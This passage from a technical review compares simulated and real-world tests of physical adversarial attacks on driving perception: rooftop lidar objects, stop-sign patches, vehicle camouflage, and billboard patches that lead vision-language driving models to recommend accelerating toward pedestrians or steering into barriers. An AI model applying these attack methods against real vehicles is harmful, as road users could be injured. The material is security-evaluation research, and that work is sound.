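| SECOND | 9.6% | 17.2% | 47.0% | 46.0% |

The sphere was two to five times as effective in CARLA as on KITTI. The optimised object was more effective than the sphere against every detector on KITTI, by 8 to 22 points, but only against PointRCNN in CARLA. The version that lowers the confidence score produced the same pattern.

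The optimised object reduced Voxel R-CNN's precision by 29.8% on KITTI and 31.9% in CARLA. The optimised shape accounts for nearly 19 of the 30 points lost on KITTI, but for none of the loss in CARLA. A researcher who compared only the overall success rates would therefore wrongly conclude that CARLA predicts the real result almost perfectly.

The difference between KITTI and CARLA is even larger when Cheng and colleagues score the boxes from above, ignoring height. The sphere then lowered Voxel R-CNN's score by 1.2% on KITTI and 29.1% in CARLA, and SECOND's by 1.3% and 43.9%. If a detector stretches a 1.5-metre-high box to 2.2 metres to include the sphere, the 3D overlap falls to 68%, just below the required 70%, and the car counts as missed even though the box still covers the right area of road. Errors in height could therefore explain most of the sphere's effect on these two detectors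 on KITTI, but not in CARLA.

Some of the gap may come from the scoring. KITTI provides labelled 3D boxes, whereas KITTI-CARLA labels only the type of object that each point belongs to. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran the victim model on the clean CARLA scans and treated its own boxes as the truth if they overlapped the car points by more than 70%. This has three consequences:

- A car that the detector misses on the clean scan drops out of the test, so the score hides any weakness on unattacked CARLA scans.
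- A box that the detector found only narrowly counts as a true car, and such boxes are the easiest to lose.
- Any large change in a box counts as damage, even if it brings the box closer to the real car.

The 15% and 48% figures for PointRCNN therefore don't measure quite the same thing, and domain shift may explain only part of the difference. Comparing the sphere with the optimised object is safer, because both are tested on the same boxes in the same scans.

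That result has two possible explanations. The detectors may have been so unsure of some simulated cars that any rooftop object hid them, so optimising the shape made little difference. Or the optimised shape may have depended on details of KITTI scans that are missing in CARLA. If a new object optimised directly on CARLA scans showed a clear gain over the sphere, that would favour the second explanation. Neither explanation holds for every detector, because the optimised objects clearly outperformed the sphere against PointPillars in CARLA's driving scenarios.

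### Retraining the victim model

The usual remedy is to train the victim model on simulator images before attacking it. Li and colleagues did this because the public versions of YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 performed poorly on CARLA images. They started from weights trained on COCO photographs and continued training on CARLA images. Both detectors then had an AP above 99% for cars without a patch or camouflage, so a failure to recognise ordinary rendered cars can't explain the later misses.

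The random-patch control is still necessary when a detector has a high clean score. The random patch reached its 75.4% attack success rate against the retrained YOLOv5. Training on ordinary CARLA cars doesn't necessarily teach a detector to recognise one with a patch on the back.

After retraining on simulated images, the tested model is no longer the deployed one, and the two can perform very differently. Pasios and Nikolaidis took a DeepLabV3 model pretrained on COCO photographs and trained it on images from Town10HD. It scored 56.2% on other images from that map but only 16.5% on Cityscapes, where the model trained on real streets scored 51.5%. For cars, the two models scored 33% and 84% on Cityscapes. Nobody would put the simulator-trained model in a vehicle, so a manufacturer can learn little from its weaknesses about the model trained on real streets. Retraining on a mixture of real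 and simulated images should do less harm, but a study would have to report the retrained model's score on real photographs to show this.

Retraining can also overcorrect. CARLA has a limited set of car models, and a detector trained on them repeatedly may score them higher than the deployed detector scores real cars. In the bell-curve example, suppose that retraining raises $\mu$ from 1 to 3. The detector then finds 99.9% of the cars without the sticker and 97.7% with it, an ASR of 2%. The ASR on real photographs was 14%, so the simulator now underestimates the attack. To avoid this, researchers would have to match the detector's scores on clean simulated cars to its scores on clean real ones, rather than maximize them.

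A pattern optimised against the retrained weights may exploit features that the original model doesn't use. Researchers can check this with little effort by testing the finished pattern and its control on both models. If the pattern beats the control only on the retrained one, the result may be weak evidence about the deployed system.

### Making the images more realistic

Researchers can instead keep the victim model unchanged and alter the images, for example with the CARLA2Real filter. When Pasios and Nikolaidis ran the Cityscapes-trained DeepLabV3 model on the filtered images, it regained part of its lost accuracy.

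| Test images | IoU, Town10HD | IoU, Town01 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CARLA | 28.2% | 34.7% |
| Translated by VSAIT, an older method | 31.2% | 37.9% |
| Translated by CARLA2Real | 34.6% | 44.0% |
| Real Cityscapes photographs, for comparison | 51.5% | 51.5% |

CARLA2Real's translation closed 27% of the gap to real photographs on Town10HD and 55% on Town01. These are averages over many kinds of object, and traffic signs, a common target of attacks, may benefit less. On real traffic signs, models trained on the original Town10HD images scored 2.0%, models trained on the translated images scored 2.4%, and the model trained on Cityscapes scored 25.0%. For roads, translation raised the score from 28% to 85%.

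*Effects of Sim2Real Image Translation on Lane Keeping Assist System in CARLA* (2022) also reports that a lane-keeping system's driving came closer to its real-world results after image translation. However, lane markings are ordinary features of the real roads the translation network learned from, whereas it would have no comparable real examples of an adversarial texture.

The two remedies don't combine well. The model trained on original Town10HD images fell from 56.2% to 32.8% on the translated versions, and the Town01 model fell from 62.3% to 22.5%. A victim model retrained on untranslated CARLA images would therefore face a new domain shift if it were then tested on translated ones.

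CARLA2Real's training discourages changes in structure and also uses a second network, the discriminator, which scores how real each region looks for its type of object, such as a car or the sky. The translation network thus learns to make the cars in CARLA's catalogue resemble the cars on German streets. After training, the translation network runs without the discriminator and applies what it has learned to any car, including a camouflaged one.

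Several of the network's habits could change an attack:

- It mainly alters materials, and vehicles are among the objects that change most. It tends to make them glossier, which can lower the contrast of a pattern.
- It smooths jagged edges when it imitates Cityscapes. That could weaken a mosaic texture that depends on sharp blocks. The KITTI version keeps jagged edges because KITTI's own photographs have them, so the same texture might work in one style and fail in the other.
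- It works on images of 960 by 540 pixels. With a 90-degree field of view, a 10-inch patch 20 metres away spans only six pixels, which leaves little detail to preserve.

The network also receives the engine's records, which include each surface's colour without light or shadow, so it gets the pattern twice. This gives an adversarial texture some protection, but whether this is enough to preserve the texture is an open question.

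The pattern might also disrupt the translation network. *Deceiving Image-to-Image Translation Networks for Autonomous Driving with Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) covers attacks on such networks. If a camouflage makes the translator blend the car into the road, the detector will miss the car, and the simulated attack will count as a success. A real autonomous car has no translator between its camera and its detector, so the same camouflage could fail on the road. The risk is greatest if the attacker includes the translator in the optimisation.

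## From missed detections to driving failures

A detector can miss a stop sign in almost every frame near the junction and the car can still stop at the line. Driving software combines detections over time and may check them against other sensors or a map before it plans a speed. Testing a detector on a set of images leaves out these steps. A closed-loop simulator runs the whole sequence and moves the car accordingly, so it can count violations and crashes as well as missed detections.

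Few studies of attacks and defences for autonomous driving test the effect on the whole system. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 53 such papers and found that only about a quarter of the works did so. For attacks on camera object detection, the share was 7.4%.

### A sign that disappears too late

The detector usually passes its output to a tracker, which links detections in successive frames into a track. When the detector misses the sign, the tracker predicts where the sign should be and keeps the track for a while. Some software then merges the track with data from other sensors or a map. A planner then compares the distance to the stop line with the braking distance $v^2/(2a)$, where $v$ is the car's speed and $a$ its deceleration.

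Shen and colleagues' test platform, PASS, processes 20 frames per second. Its tracker creates a track after detections in four frames and deletes it after 40 misses in a row, which takes two seconds. The planner brakes at 3.4 m/s². Suppose a patch hides the sign completely within 10 metres and not at all beyond. The car approaches at 25 mph (11.2 m/s), and its camera will be 4 metres from the sign when the car stops at the line.

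1. Far from the sign, the detector finds it in four frames, and the tracker creates a track.
2. The car needs 18.4 metres to stop, so the planner starts braking 22.4 metres from the sign.
3. At 10 metres, the detector loses the sign. The car has slowed to 6.4 m/s and has 6 metres left to travel. The tracker keeps the track and starts counting misses.
4. The car stops 1.9 seconds later, after about 38 misses, just before the tracker would have deleted the track.

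The patch hid the sign in every frame within 10 metres but had no effect on how the car drove. If it had hidden the sign starting at 15 metres, the car would have needed 2.5 seconds to stop. The tracker would have deleted the sign's track while the car was still moving, and PASS's planner would have sped up again.

A single detection also restarts the count. If the detector misses each frame independently with probability $p$, the chance of 40 misses in a row is $p^{40}$, which is 1.5% for a detector that misses 90% of frames and 45% for one that misses 98%. Real misses tend to cluster because successive frames look alike, so long runs of misses are more common than they would be if misses were independent.

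### Three stop-sign attacks in PASS

Shen and colleagues tested three attacks on a straight city road in SVL, another driving simulator. They varied the speed (five values from 10 to 30 mph), lighting (sunrise, noon and sunset) and weather (sunny, cloudy and rainy). *ShapeShifter* attacked Faster R-CNN, and RP2, the stop-sign attack by Eykholt and colleagues, attacked YOLO v2. The team couldn't reproduce the third attack, SIB from *Seeing isn't Believing*, so they dropped detections at random at the rates in that paper.

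The table gives the *ShapeShifter* results at noon in sunny weather, for one version of the driving software. Each row averages ten runs.

| Speed | Sign missed within 10 m | Sign missed within 20 m | Sign missed within 30 m | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 91.3% | 78.8% | 67.4% | 100% |
| 15 mph | 99.8% | 82.2% | 60.4% | 0% |
| 20 mph | 100.0% | 87.8% | 68.6% | 0% |
| 25 mph | 100.0% | 88.0% | 69.2% | 0% |
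| 30 mph | 100.0% | 88.7% | 71.2% | 0% |

Within 10 metres of the sign, the attack hid it least often at 10 mph. Yet the car ran the sign only at that speed, and it did so in every run without stopping at all. Shen and colleagues explain that a slow car records more frames as it approaches, so the attack can hide the sign for long enough that the tracker drops it. A second version of the software failed in the same way. With the third, apparently the one that combines the detections with a stop sign stored in its map, the car stopped at every speed.

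RP2 and SIB caused no violations at any speed. At 10 mph, the detector missed the sign for 50 frames in a row under each attack, which is longer than the tracker's limit. Such a stretch does little harm if it ends well before the car has to brake, because four later detections are enough to create a new track. For SIB, random sampling may also have made the attack look weaker than it is. Its highest published success rate is 94%, and at that rate the probability of 40 independent misses in a row is 8%.

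Shen and colleagues compared simulated and real-road results only for detections, which correlated well. They didn't test whether a real car would stop for the printed sign.

### Real detection rates in a simulated drive

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, combined physical and simulated tests without rendering the attack. They printed full-size stop signs, stood them beside a real road and filmed them with a phone from the driving lane, at distances from 45 metres down to 4. Earlier studies had mostly moved the camera straight towards the sign, which a car would not do. The team divided the approach into nine stretches and used at least 400 frames from each to measure how often each detector found the sign.

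The driving was then simulated in SVL. The simulator has the exact position of its stop sign, so it can supply a perfect detection in every frame. The researchers dropped these detections at random to match the measured miss rates. If a detector had missed the real sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the simulated car lost 60% of its detections at that distance. Tracking, planning and braking ran as usual.

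This hybrid design needs no model of ink, gloss, light or the camera, because the measured rates already include their effects. It also avoids domain shift, since the detector runs only on real images. However, the rates apply only to the filming conditions, which were sunny days and one phone. The simulator also treats each frame separately, so it may underestimate violations. If a detector finds the sign only in the first tenth of a stretch, the real tracker would have one long gap between detections, whereas random sampling scatters the same number of detections over the whole stretch and keeps restarting the count.

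The team first tested five pairings of an existing attack and a detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs per speed. The car never ran the stop sign, although the attacks had average success rates of 5% to 71% on the detectors. The 71%, for RP2 against YOLO v2, is misleading because YOLO v2 never detected even a clean sign beyond 20 metres. A clean sign would score 66% by the same formula.

Wang and colleagues then changed the optimisation, in a method they call SysAdv. EOT usually samples all sign sizes within some range equally often. But a sign of width $L$ at distance $d$ spans $s = fL/d$ pixels. For a car at constant speed $v$, whose camera has focal length $f$ and takes $\eta$ frames per second, the number of frames per pixel of sign size is

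$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta\,f\,L}{v\,s^2}$$

The car therefore records far more frames of a small, distant sign than of a large, close one, so SysAdv samples each size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/s^2$. It only includes sizes for distances between the farthest point at which the detector can find a clean sign and the braking distance, because any closer the car can't stop in time.

The next table gives the share of runs in which the car failed to stop at the stop sign. It covers only cases in which the car always stopped for a clean sign. FTE is a stop-sign attack from 2022.

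| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | New size sampling | New range | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

The 10% required an additional term that favours smooth patterns. On average, the two changes together raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points. For FTE against YOLOv5, violations at 35 mph went from none to all ten runs, although the detector's overall miss rate rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%.

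Faster cars were easier to fool here, whereas in PASS only the slowest car failed. The improved FTE patch hid the sign from YOLOv5 in at least 93% of frames beyond 20 metres but in only 4% between 10 and 15 metres. A car at 35 mph has to decide while the sign is far away, but a car at 25 mph can decide at closer distances, where the patch rarely works. *ShapeShifter* was most effective at close range, which matters only for a slow car.

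The results also depend on how many missed frames the tracker allows before it deletes a track. Both studies mainly used a limit of 40, which comes from a research paper, but Apollo's limit is six and Autoware's is five. With those lower limits and gentle braking, the original FTE patch caused violations at 35 mph in 20% and 50% of runs. When the car could brake at 6 m/s², it always stopped, because it could wait until it was closer to the sign. The finding that older attacks never cause violations therefore depends partly on the unusually high 40-frame limit. SysAdv's version of the patch succeeded in at least 90% of runs with every combination of settings.

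Older attacks also did better against pedestrian detection. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average with an existing adversarial T-shirt pattern, and in 82% with SysAdv's version. The results table doesn't include a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so some of these collisions might have happened without the attack.

### Rules that overrule the model

A patch can also fool a driving model and still fail because other software corrects the model's output. Wong and colleagues attacked three complete driving systems (TCP, NEAT and Rails) at two places in one CARLA town. Some patches were meant to stop the car and others to steer it out of its lane.

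The stopping patches worked on all three systems. For TCP, Wong and colleagues also tried a patch of random noise, and the car drove past it normally, so the optimised pattern caused the stop. The patches had one artificial advantage, which was that the team had switched off CARLA's lighting effects for them, so their colours stayed the same in any simulated sunlight.

Steering was harder to attack. TCP and NEAT predict a series of points for the car to follow, and a PID controller turns these into steering commands by continually correcting the gap between the intended and actual course. If the predicted points lead too far from the next GPS target on the route, a rule directs the car toward that target instead. The patches shifted the predicted points, but the cars stayed in their lanes.

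Wong and colleagues then disabled parts of the software to find out what had protected the cars. TCP left its lane without its GPS rules, but NEAT still followed the bend, which the team attributes to NEAT's PID controller. With the rules on, neither car left its lane even when the researchers replaced the model's prediction with a constant left turn, which is at least as strong an attack as any patch could produce. They calculate that these rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the town.

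Such a rule might protect a real car less. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, more than the width of a lane, so a manufacturer might have to loosen the limit at which the rule takes over.

### Patches on vision-language driving models

Some newer systems use a vision-language model, which describes the scene and recommends an action in words, based on camera images. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these systems in CARLA. In one scenario, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crossing. In the other, a patch on a billboard was meant to make it recommend turning right off a highway into a concrete barrier. The attack uses only the model's answers, about 6,000 per patch.

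| System | Crossing | Highway | Combined | Without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 76.0% | 3.8% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 73.5% | 5.1% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 75.0% | 6.3% |

Each percentage is the share of frames in which the system recommended the dangerous action. Fernandez and colleagues describe their experiments as closed-loop but do not report collisions or lane departures, so these are component-level results. The comparison also does not include an ordinary advertisement in the same place.

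The combined rates are almost equal, but the systems differ between 10 and 25 metres, where the car has to decide. At those distances, OmniDrive was the most vulnerable, and LeapVAD's rate was 8 to 16 points lower than the others'. LeapVAD's output mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of attacked frames, so in at least 17% of all attacked frames it must have mentioned the pedestrian and still recommended accelerating. However, the 48% comes from a search for words such as "pedestrian", which would also count "there is no pedestrian".

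They argue that requiring several frames to agree wouldn't stop the attack, because the unsafe advice lasted for 6.2 to 7.8 frames in a row on average. With half a second between frames, that is over three seconds, longer than PASS's tracker keeps a sign it no longer detects. But the highway figures aren't quite consistent. The billboard is visible for 80 metres, which a car at a steady 85 km/h covers in 3.4 seconds, long enough for about seven frames. The study reports 8 to 12 frames per trial and an average run of 7.8 for LeapVAD. Either the car slowed down, or the frames were closer together than stated and the attack lasted for less time.

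### Errors in the loop itself

Even with perfect detections, a simulated car may not stop where a real one would. Real brakes take time to build pressure, and at 25 mph a delay of 0.3 seconds adds 3.4 metres to the stopping distance. A car that stops exactly at the line in a simulator without this delay would overshoot it on the road, with or without a patch. CARLA's rain changes the images but not the tyres' grip, which researchers have to reduce separately. PASS's gentle braking is possible on most wet roads, but braking at 6 m/s² may not be.

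Many simulated tests ignore computing time because they pause the world until the driving software has responded. A vision-language model that takes a second to write its answer is not penalised for the delay, although a real car at 85 km/h would travel 24 metres in that second. Such tests would also miss attacks that work by slowing the software down, such as SlowTrack, which *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists with a crash rate of 95%. Slow computers can also help a car. If a tracker deletes a sign after 40 missed frames, halving the frame rate doubles the time it keeps the sign.

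The software in these tests is simpler than a production car's. PASS's stop-sign pipeline has one detector, a tracker, a basic lane-following planner and, in two of its three versions, a map. Additional cameras, radar or a separate emergency braking system would give the car more chances to detect a sign or an obstacle, so a violation in PASS may overstate the danger.

Traffic also affects the result. PASS measures whether the car crosses a stop line, but a crash requires another road user at the junction. On a busy road, a car ahead may stop at the sign and force the attacked car to stop too. In a scripted scene, other vehicles may stay on their planned path when real drivers would brake or swerve, which inflates the crash rate.

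### Sign memory in production cars

None of these four simulator studies checked its driving results on a real vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the gap between detector errors and driving that SysAdv revealed as a reason for closed-loop tests on real hardware. The closest evidence from ordinary cars comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, in which Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the sign displays of four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They drove each car at 5 mph past signs with RP2, SIB and FTE patches optimised on public detectors. Every car displayed the clean signs each time. The attacks failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and patch, and succeeded in all three for the other two.

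The team then showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove on. Three of the four cars still registered the missing sign after 60 seconds. They store the sign's location until the car has passed it, whereas PASS's tracker deletes it after two seconds. Against this kind of memory, a hiding attack has to work every time the car could detect the sign, while an attack that creates a false sign has to work only once. With ten independent detection attempts and a 50% attack success rate at each, the hiding attack succeeds 0.1% of the time and the false-sign attack 99.9%.

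Memory can't explain all 28 failures, because the car without it resisted all six patches it faced, and both successful attacks were on a car with it. Patches optimised on public detectors may not have fooled the detectors in most of these cars. The tests also measured what appeared on the dashboard, not whether a car braked. The low speed, which helped *ShapeShifter* in PASS, would make a hiding attack harder here, because a slow car has more chances to detect the sign and never deletes it from memory early.

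## Signs, billboards and vehicles tested in both settings

The most direct way to check a simulated result is to build the attack and repeat the test with a real camera. The difference between the two results measures the simulator's error only if the tests are otherwise alike, and published tests of signs, billboards and vehicles usually aren't. Some teams print a different patch from the one they simulated, some photograph the object from different angles, and most leave out the control object in at least one setting.

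### What a full paired test needs

A paired test runs the same attack on the same victim model under matched conditions in simulation and in reality. A full one has to match six things:

- The artefact: the print comes from the same file as the simulated texture, and goes on an object of the same size and shape.
- The victim model, with the same weights and detection threshold.
- The camera settings, especially resolution, field of view and exposure.
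- The poses, meaning the mix of distances and angles, and the light at each.
- The success rule, including how it treats objects that the model misses without any attack.
- A control object, such as a random patch, in both settings.

With a control, researchers can compare the pattern's own effect, the fall in the detection rate from the control ($d_c$) to the attack ($d_a$), across the two settings:

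$$(d_c - d_a)_{\text{sim}} \quad \text{and} \quad (d_c - d_a)_{\text{real}}$$

Without it, a simulator that exaggerates the effect of any added object can look accurate by coincidence, as CARLA did with the rooftop lidar objects.

A different mix of viewing angles is enough to make the ASR differ between simulation and reality. Suppose a camouflage hides a car in 90% of front views and 50% of side views, both in the simulator and on the road. If side views make up half of the simulated images but three quarters of the real ones, and the rest are front views, the ASR is 70% in simulation and 60% in reality.

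Six tests come close enough to judge by this list. Three are from projects already described: the PASS driving platform and the vehicle camouflages RAUCA and PAV-Camou. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues put patches on simulated billboards and a printed poster. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents JMOF, another vehicle camouflage. *Physical Adversarial Attacks vs The Sim-to-Real Gap*, a blog post by Two Six Technologies, describes two attempts to hide a person.

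| Test | Same artefact | Same victim model | Same camera and poses | Same success rule | Control in both settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASS, stop sign | Apparently | Yes | Same speed and distance, different cameras | Compares confidence, not ASR | None reported |
| Billboard patches | No | No, retrained for CARLA | No | No real-world score | Yes |
| JMOF, 1:18 car | Yes, reduced | Yes | Not stated | Yes | None reported |
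| RAUCA, 1:12 car | Yes, reduced | Yes | No | Yes | Only in CARLA |
| PAV-Camou, 1:20 car | Yes, reduced | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Duct tape on a person | Rebuilt by hand | Apparently | No | No counts | None reported |

None of the six tests uses the same success rule in both settings and also includes a control in both. All six are also component-level tests, so none compares how a real car and a simulated car would behave.

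### One stop sign on twenty drives

Shen and colleagues used the *ShapeShifter* stop sign to test how well PASS's simulator matches reality. They reserved a dead-end road, laid the printed sign over a portable one and drove towards it at 10 mph from 300 feet away, with an iPhone 11 on the windscreen. They drove past 20 times with the sign in different places. In the SVL simulator they recorded only one drive, on a similar road, because they found that simulated results vary little.

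Shen and colleagues then ran the detector on every frame, at 20 frames per second, and recorded its confidence that a stop sign was present. The correlation between the simulated drive and each real one averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. By a common rule of thumb, a correlation above 0.5 is strong, and they conclude that the simulator is accurate enough for this kind of security test.

If $s_t$ is the simulated confidence at time $t$ and $q_t$ the real one, the correlation is

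$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})(q_t-\bar{q})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})^2 \,\sum_t (q_t-\bar{q})^2}}$$

The correlation $r$ measures whether the two curves rise and fall together, regardless of their levels. Halving every real-world confidence score would leave $r$ unchanged, but it could push all the scores below the detection threshold and raise the ASR from 50% to 100%.

Distance also raises the correlation. At 10 mph the drive lasts about 20 seconds, and two thirds of the frames come from more than 30 metres away, where the sign looks small. If the detector barely registers the sign at that range in either setting, its confidence is close to zero in both, whatever is printed on the sign. The next table gives invented figures for an approach divided into nine equal stretches.

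| Distance to sign | Simulated confidence | Real confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 30 m (six stretches) | 0 | 0 |
| 30 to 20 m | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 to 10 m | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 to 0 m | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With PASS's threshold of 0.3 for this detector, the simulated attack hides the sign over the last 20 metres, but the real attack fails throughout the last 30. The correlation is still 0.69, within the range that Shen and colleagues report, though it is −0.72 over the last three stretches alone.

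Their actual curves may agree much better than these. Repeating the drives with a plain sign would help show how much of the 0.75 comes from distance. If the plain sign's curve matched the simulated attack almost as well, most of it would. Comparing the 20 real drives with each other, which gives 190 pairs, could also provide a ceiling. A simulator that reaches 0.75 is about as good as another drive if two real drives typically correlate at 0.8, but not if they correlate at 0.98. All 20 correlations pass the usual significance test, but this adds little because even a correlation of 0.10 would pass with some 400 frames treated as independent.

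An appendix to the same paper gives more direct evidence on ASR. Shen and colleagues generated a *ShapeShifter* sign with the original code and placed it in the simulator at the 15 combinations of distance and angle from the original paper. The simulated sign succeeded at 12, and the original printed sign at 11. The results differed only at 25 feet straight ahead, where only the simulated sign worked. Fourteen matches out of 15 is good agreement, since two unrelated tests with these success rates would match in nine or ten cases on average.

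They also wrote their own version of RP2, the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues. Their version hid the sign in 66.4% of simulated frames within 30 feet, close to the 63.5% published for real stickers outdoors. This is weaker evidence for the simulator than the close figures suggest, because the real stickers scored 85.0% indoors, and another real location might also have given a figure far from 66.4%. In both comparisons, the simulated pattern was new and the real result came from another team's print and camera.

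### Patches on billboards and a poster

Nesti and colleagues attacked segmentation models and measured the models' mean IoU, the average over all object types. They first pasted patches into Cityscapes photographs, some optimised with EOT and some for one fixed position. They then put new patches on three billboards in CARLA's Town01, where the engine rendered them with the rest of the scene.

Both tests included a random patch, so the effect of the optimised pattern can be separated from the effect of adding any patch. The table shows how much more the optimised patch lowered mean IoU than the random patch did. The Cityscapes figures are for the smallest patch, and the CARLA figures are averages over the three billboards.

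| Model | Photographs, no EOT | Photographs, EOT | CARLA, no EOT | CARLA, EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| BiSeNet | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| DDRNet | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When pasted onto photographs, patches made without EOT degraded all three models more than EOT patches did. In CARLA, the patches without EOT had almost no effect, and the EOT patches had more. Tests on pasted patches therefore gave the wrong ranking of the two patch types for a 3D scene. The ranking of the models also changed, as DDRNet was the least affected by EOT patches on photographs and the most affected in CARLA.

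A third method, which Nesti and colleagues call a scene-specific attack, uses the exact positions of the billboard and camera from CARLA to optimise the patch in the correct perspective. Against BiSeNet at the first billboard, it lowered mean IoU by 0.13 relative to the random patch, compared with 0.08 for EOT. In other cases, the two methods' results were usually within 0.03 of each other.

The smaller effect in CARLA can't be attributed entirely to better rendering. The Cityscapes models needed retraining, so the team retrained them on 600 CARLA images and optimised new patches against the retrained models. A billboard seen from a moving car also covers a different share of the image than a fixed-size patch does.

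For the real-world test, the team collected 1,000 images by driving around their city with an action camera. They used these to optimise another patch, this time against the original ICNet, and printed it as a 1 by 2 metre poster. In the published example, the poster changed the labels of a large area, while a printed random patch did not. Parts of the scene far from the poster kept their correct labels, and the effect weakened with distance. The paper gives no IoU score for the poster.

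Nesti and colleagues conclude that the attacks are "notably less effective in the real world" and question their practical relevance. The poster may well have been weaker, but its size alone could explain that. CARLA's billboards measured 3.75 by 7.5 metres, 14 times the poster's area. From 10 metres, the poster fills as much of the picture as a billboard does from 37.5 metres. They also state that they don't investigate transfer from CARLA to the real world, so the results from the three settings shouldn't be read as one attack losing strength step by step.

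The team says they tested so little because they needed a street corner with little traffic where the model already predicted well, a large rigid surface with a high-resolution print, and steady weather. Choosing a corner where the model does well probably makes the attack harder, because the model's predictions there are more confident to begin with. Few simulated tests use scenes chosen that way.

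### Camouflage on model cars

JMOF optimises one camouflage against four detectors at once, to help it fool detectors it was not optimised against. Liu and colleagues tested it in CARLA and then on a 1:18 model car covered with printed film. They count an attack as successful if the detector's confidence falls below 50%.

| Detectors | ASR in CARLA | ASR on the 1:18 model | Drop in percentage points |
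|---|---|---|---|
| The four used in optimisation | 76.8% | 65.7% | 11.1 |
| Convolutional networks | 82.1% | 72.8% | 9.3 |
| Vision transformers | 80.0% | 70.6% | 9.4 |

The drop is small and nearly constant, but there is too little evidence to apply a ten-point correction to CARLA results in general. The account of the physical test omits the number of photographs. With 50 independent photographs, the margin of error on 65.7% would be 13 points, which is more than the drop. The three rows also share one camouflage and presumably one set of photographs, so a single cause could have lowered all of them by the same amount.

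The simulator may not be the cause of the gap between the simulated and physical results. The CARLA images covered distances of 5 to 40 metres and camera elevations of 0 to 50 degrees, while the JMOF paper describes the physical views only as diverse. It also reports that camouflages tend to do worse from the side and from low angles, so a different mix of views could produce a gap of this size. The paper attributes the gap to differences between CARLA's scenes and the real ones. That may be right, but testing it would require rebuilding the real scene in the simulator, which the paper leaves for future work. The physical results also include no random texture for comparison, and the success rule counts a missed car as a success even if the detector would have missed it without the camouflage.

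To compare several attacks in the RAUCA tests, Zhou and colleagues stuck five camouflages on 1:12 models of an Audi. They took 552 photographs of each, at noon, in the afternoon, at night and in fog from a smoke machine. The table gives YOLOv3's AP, and a lower AP means a stronger attack. DAS is an older attack that covers only part of the car.

| Texture | AP in CARLA | AP on the 1:12 model |
|---|---|---|
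| Normal paint | 0.700 | 0.770 |
| Random texture | 0.623 | Not tested |
| DAS | 0.638 | 0.756 |
| FCA | 0.555 | 0.493 |
| DTA | 0.507 | 0.339 |
| ACTIVE | 0.439 | 0.231 |
| RAUCA | 0.304 | 0.195 |

The five attacks rank in the same order in CARLA and on the physical models. Two unrelated rankings of five would match this well only once in 120 tries, so this is evidence that CARLA can rank vehicle camouflages. The absolute scores differ, however, and four of the five attacks worked better on the models than in CARLA, the opposite of the JMOF result. Zhou and colleagues suggest that they happened to photograph the models from views that are easier to attack.

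The order of the top three methods is also less certain. RAUCA's lead over ACTIVE shrank from 0.135 in CARLA to 0.036 on the model car. In artificial fog the top three changed order, with DTA at 0.158, ACTIVE at 0.163 and RAUCA at 0.200, though Zhou and colleagues note that they couldn't keep the fog equally dense for every car. No model car was tested with a random texture, so it isn't clear how much of each result comes from bold colours in general. In CARLA, the random texture did slightly better than DAS.

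Physical tests of the same attack can also differ widely, so a simulator that accurately predicts one result may be far off on another. On the 1:12 model, DTA cut YOLOv3's AP by 56% compared with normal paint. In the R-PGA paper's test on a 1:24 model, DTA cut it by only 9%.

PAV-Camou's is the only vehicle test here that includes a random texture in both settings. Liu and colleagues, a different team from JMOF's, put the 1:20 model on a turntable, filmed it from two heights and counted the frames in which each detector found it. For the simulated test, they report ASR. To make the two results roughly comparable, the last two columns show how much each texture reduced the share of frames with a detection, relative to the original car. A negative number means the detector found the textured car more often than the original.

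| Detector | Simulated ASR, random texture | Simulated ASR, PAV-Camou | Reduction on model, random texture | Reduction on model, PAV-Camou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 28% | 90% | 0% | 89% |
| YOLOv3 | 29% | 83% | 29% | 98% |
| SSD | 22% | 87% | −14% | 16% |
| DETR | 40% | 84% | 14% | 75% |
| DINO | 47% | 99% | 22% | 78% |
| DDQ | 40% | 98% | 10% | 81% |

PAV-Camou's average falls from 90% in simulation to 73% on the model, but the average for the random texture, the control, falls more, from 34% to 10%. The pattern's gain over the control is therefore 56 points in simulation and 63 on the model. The simulator overstated the attack's raw rate and the effect of an unusual paint job, but on average it got the pattern's own contribution about right.

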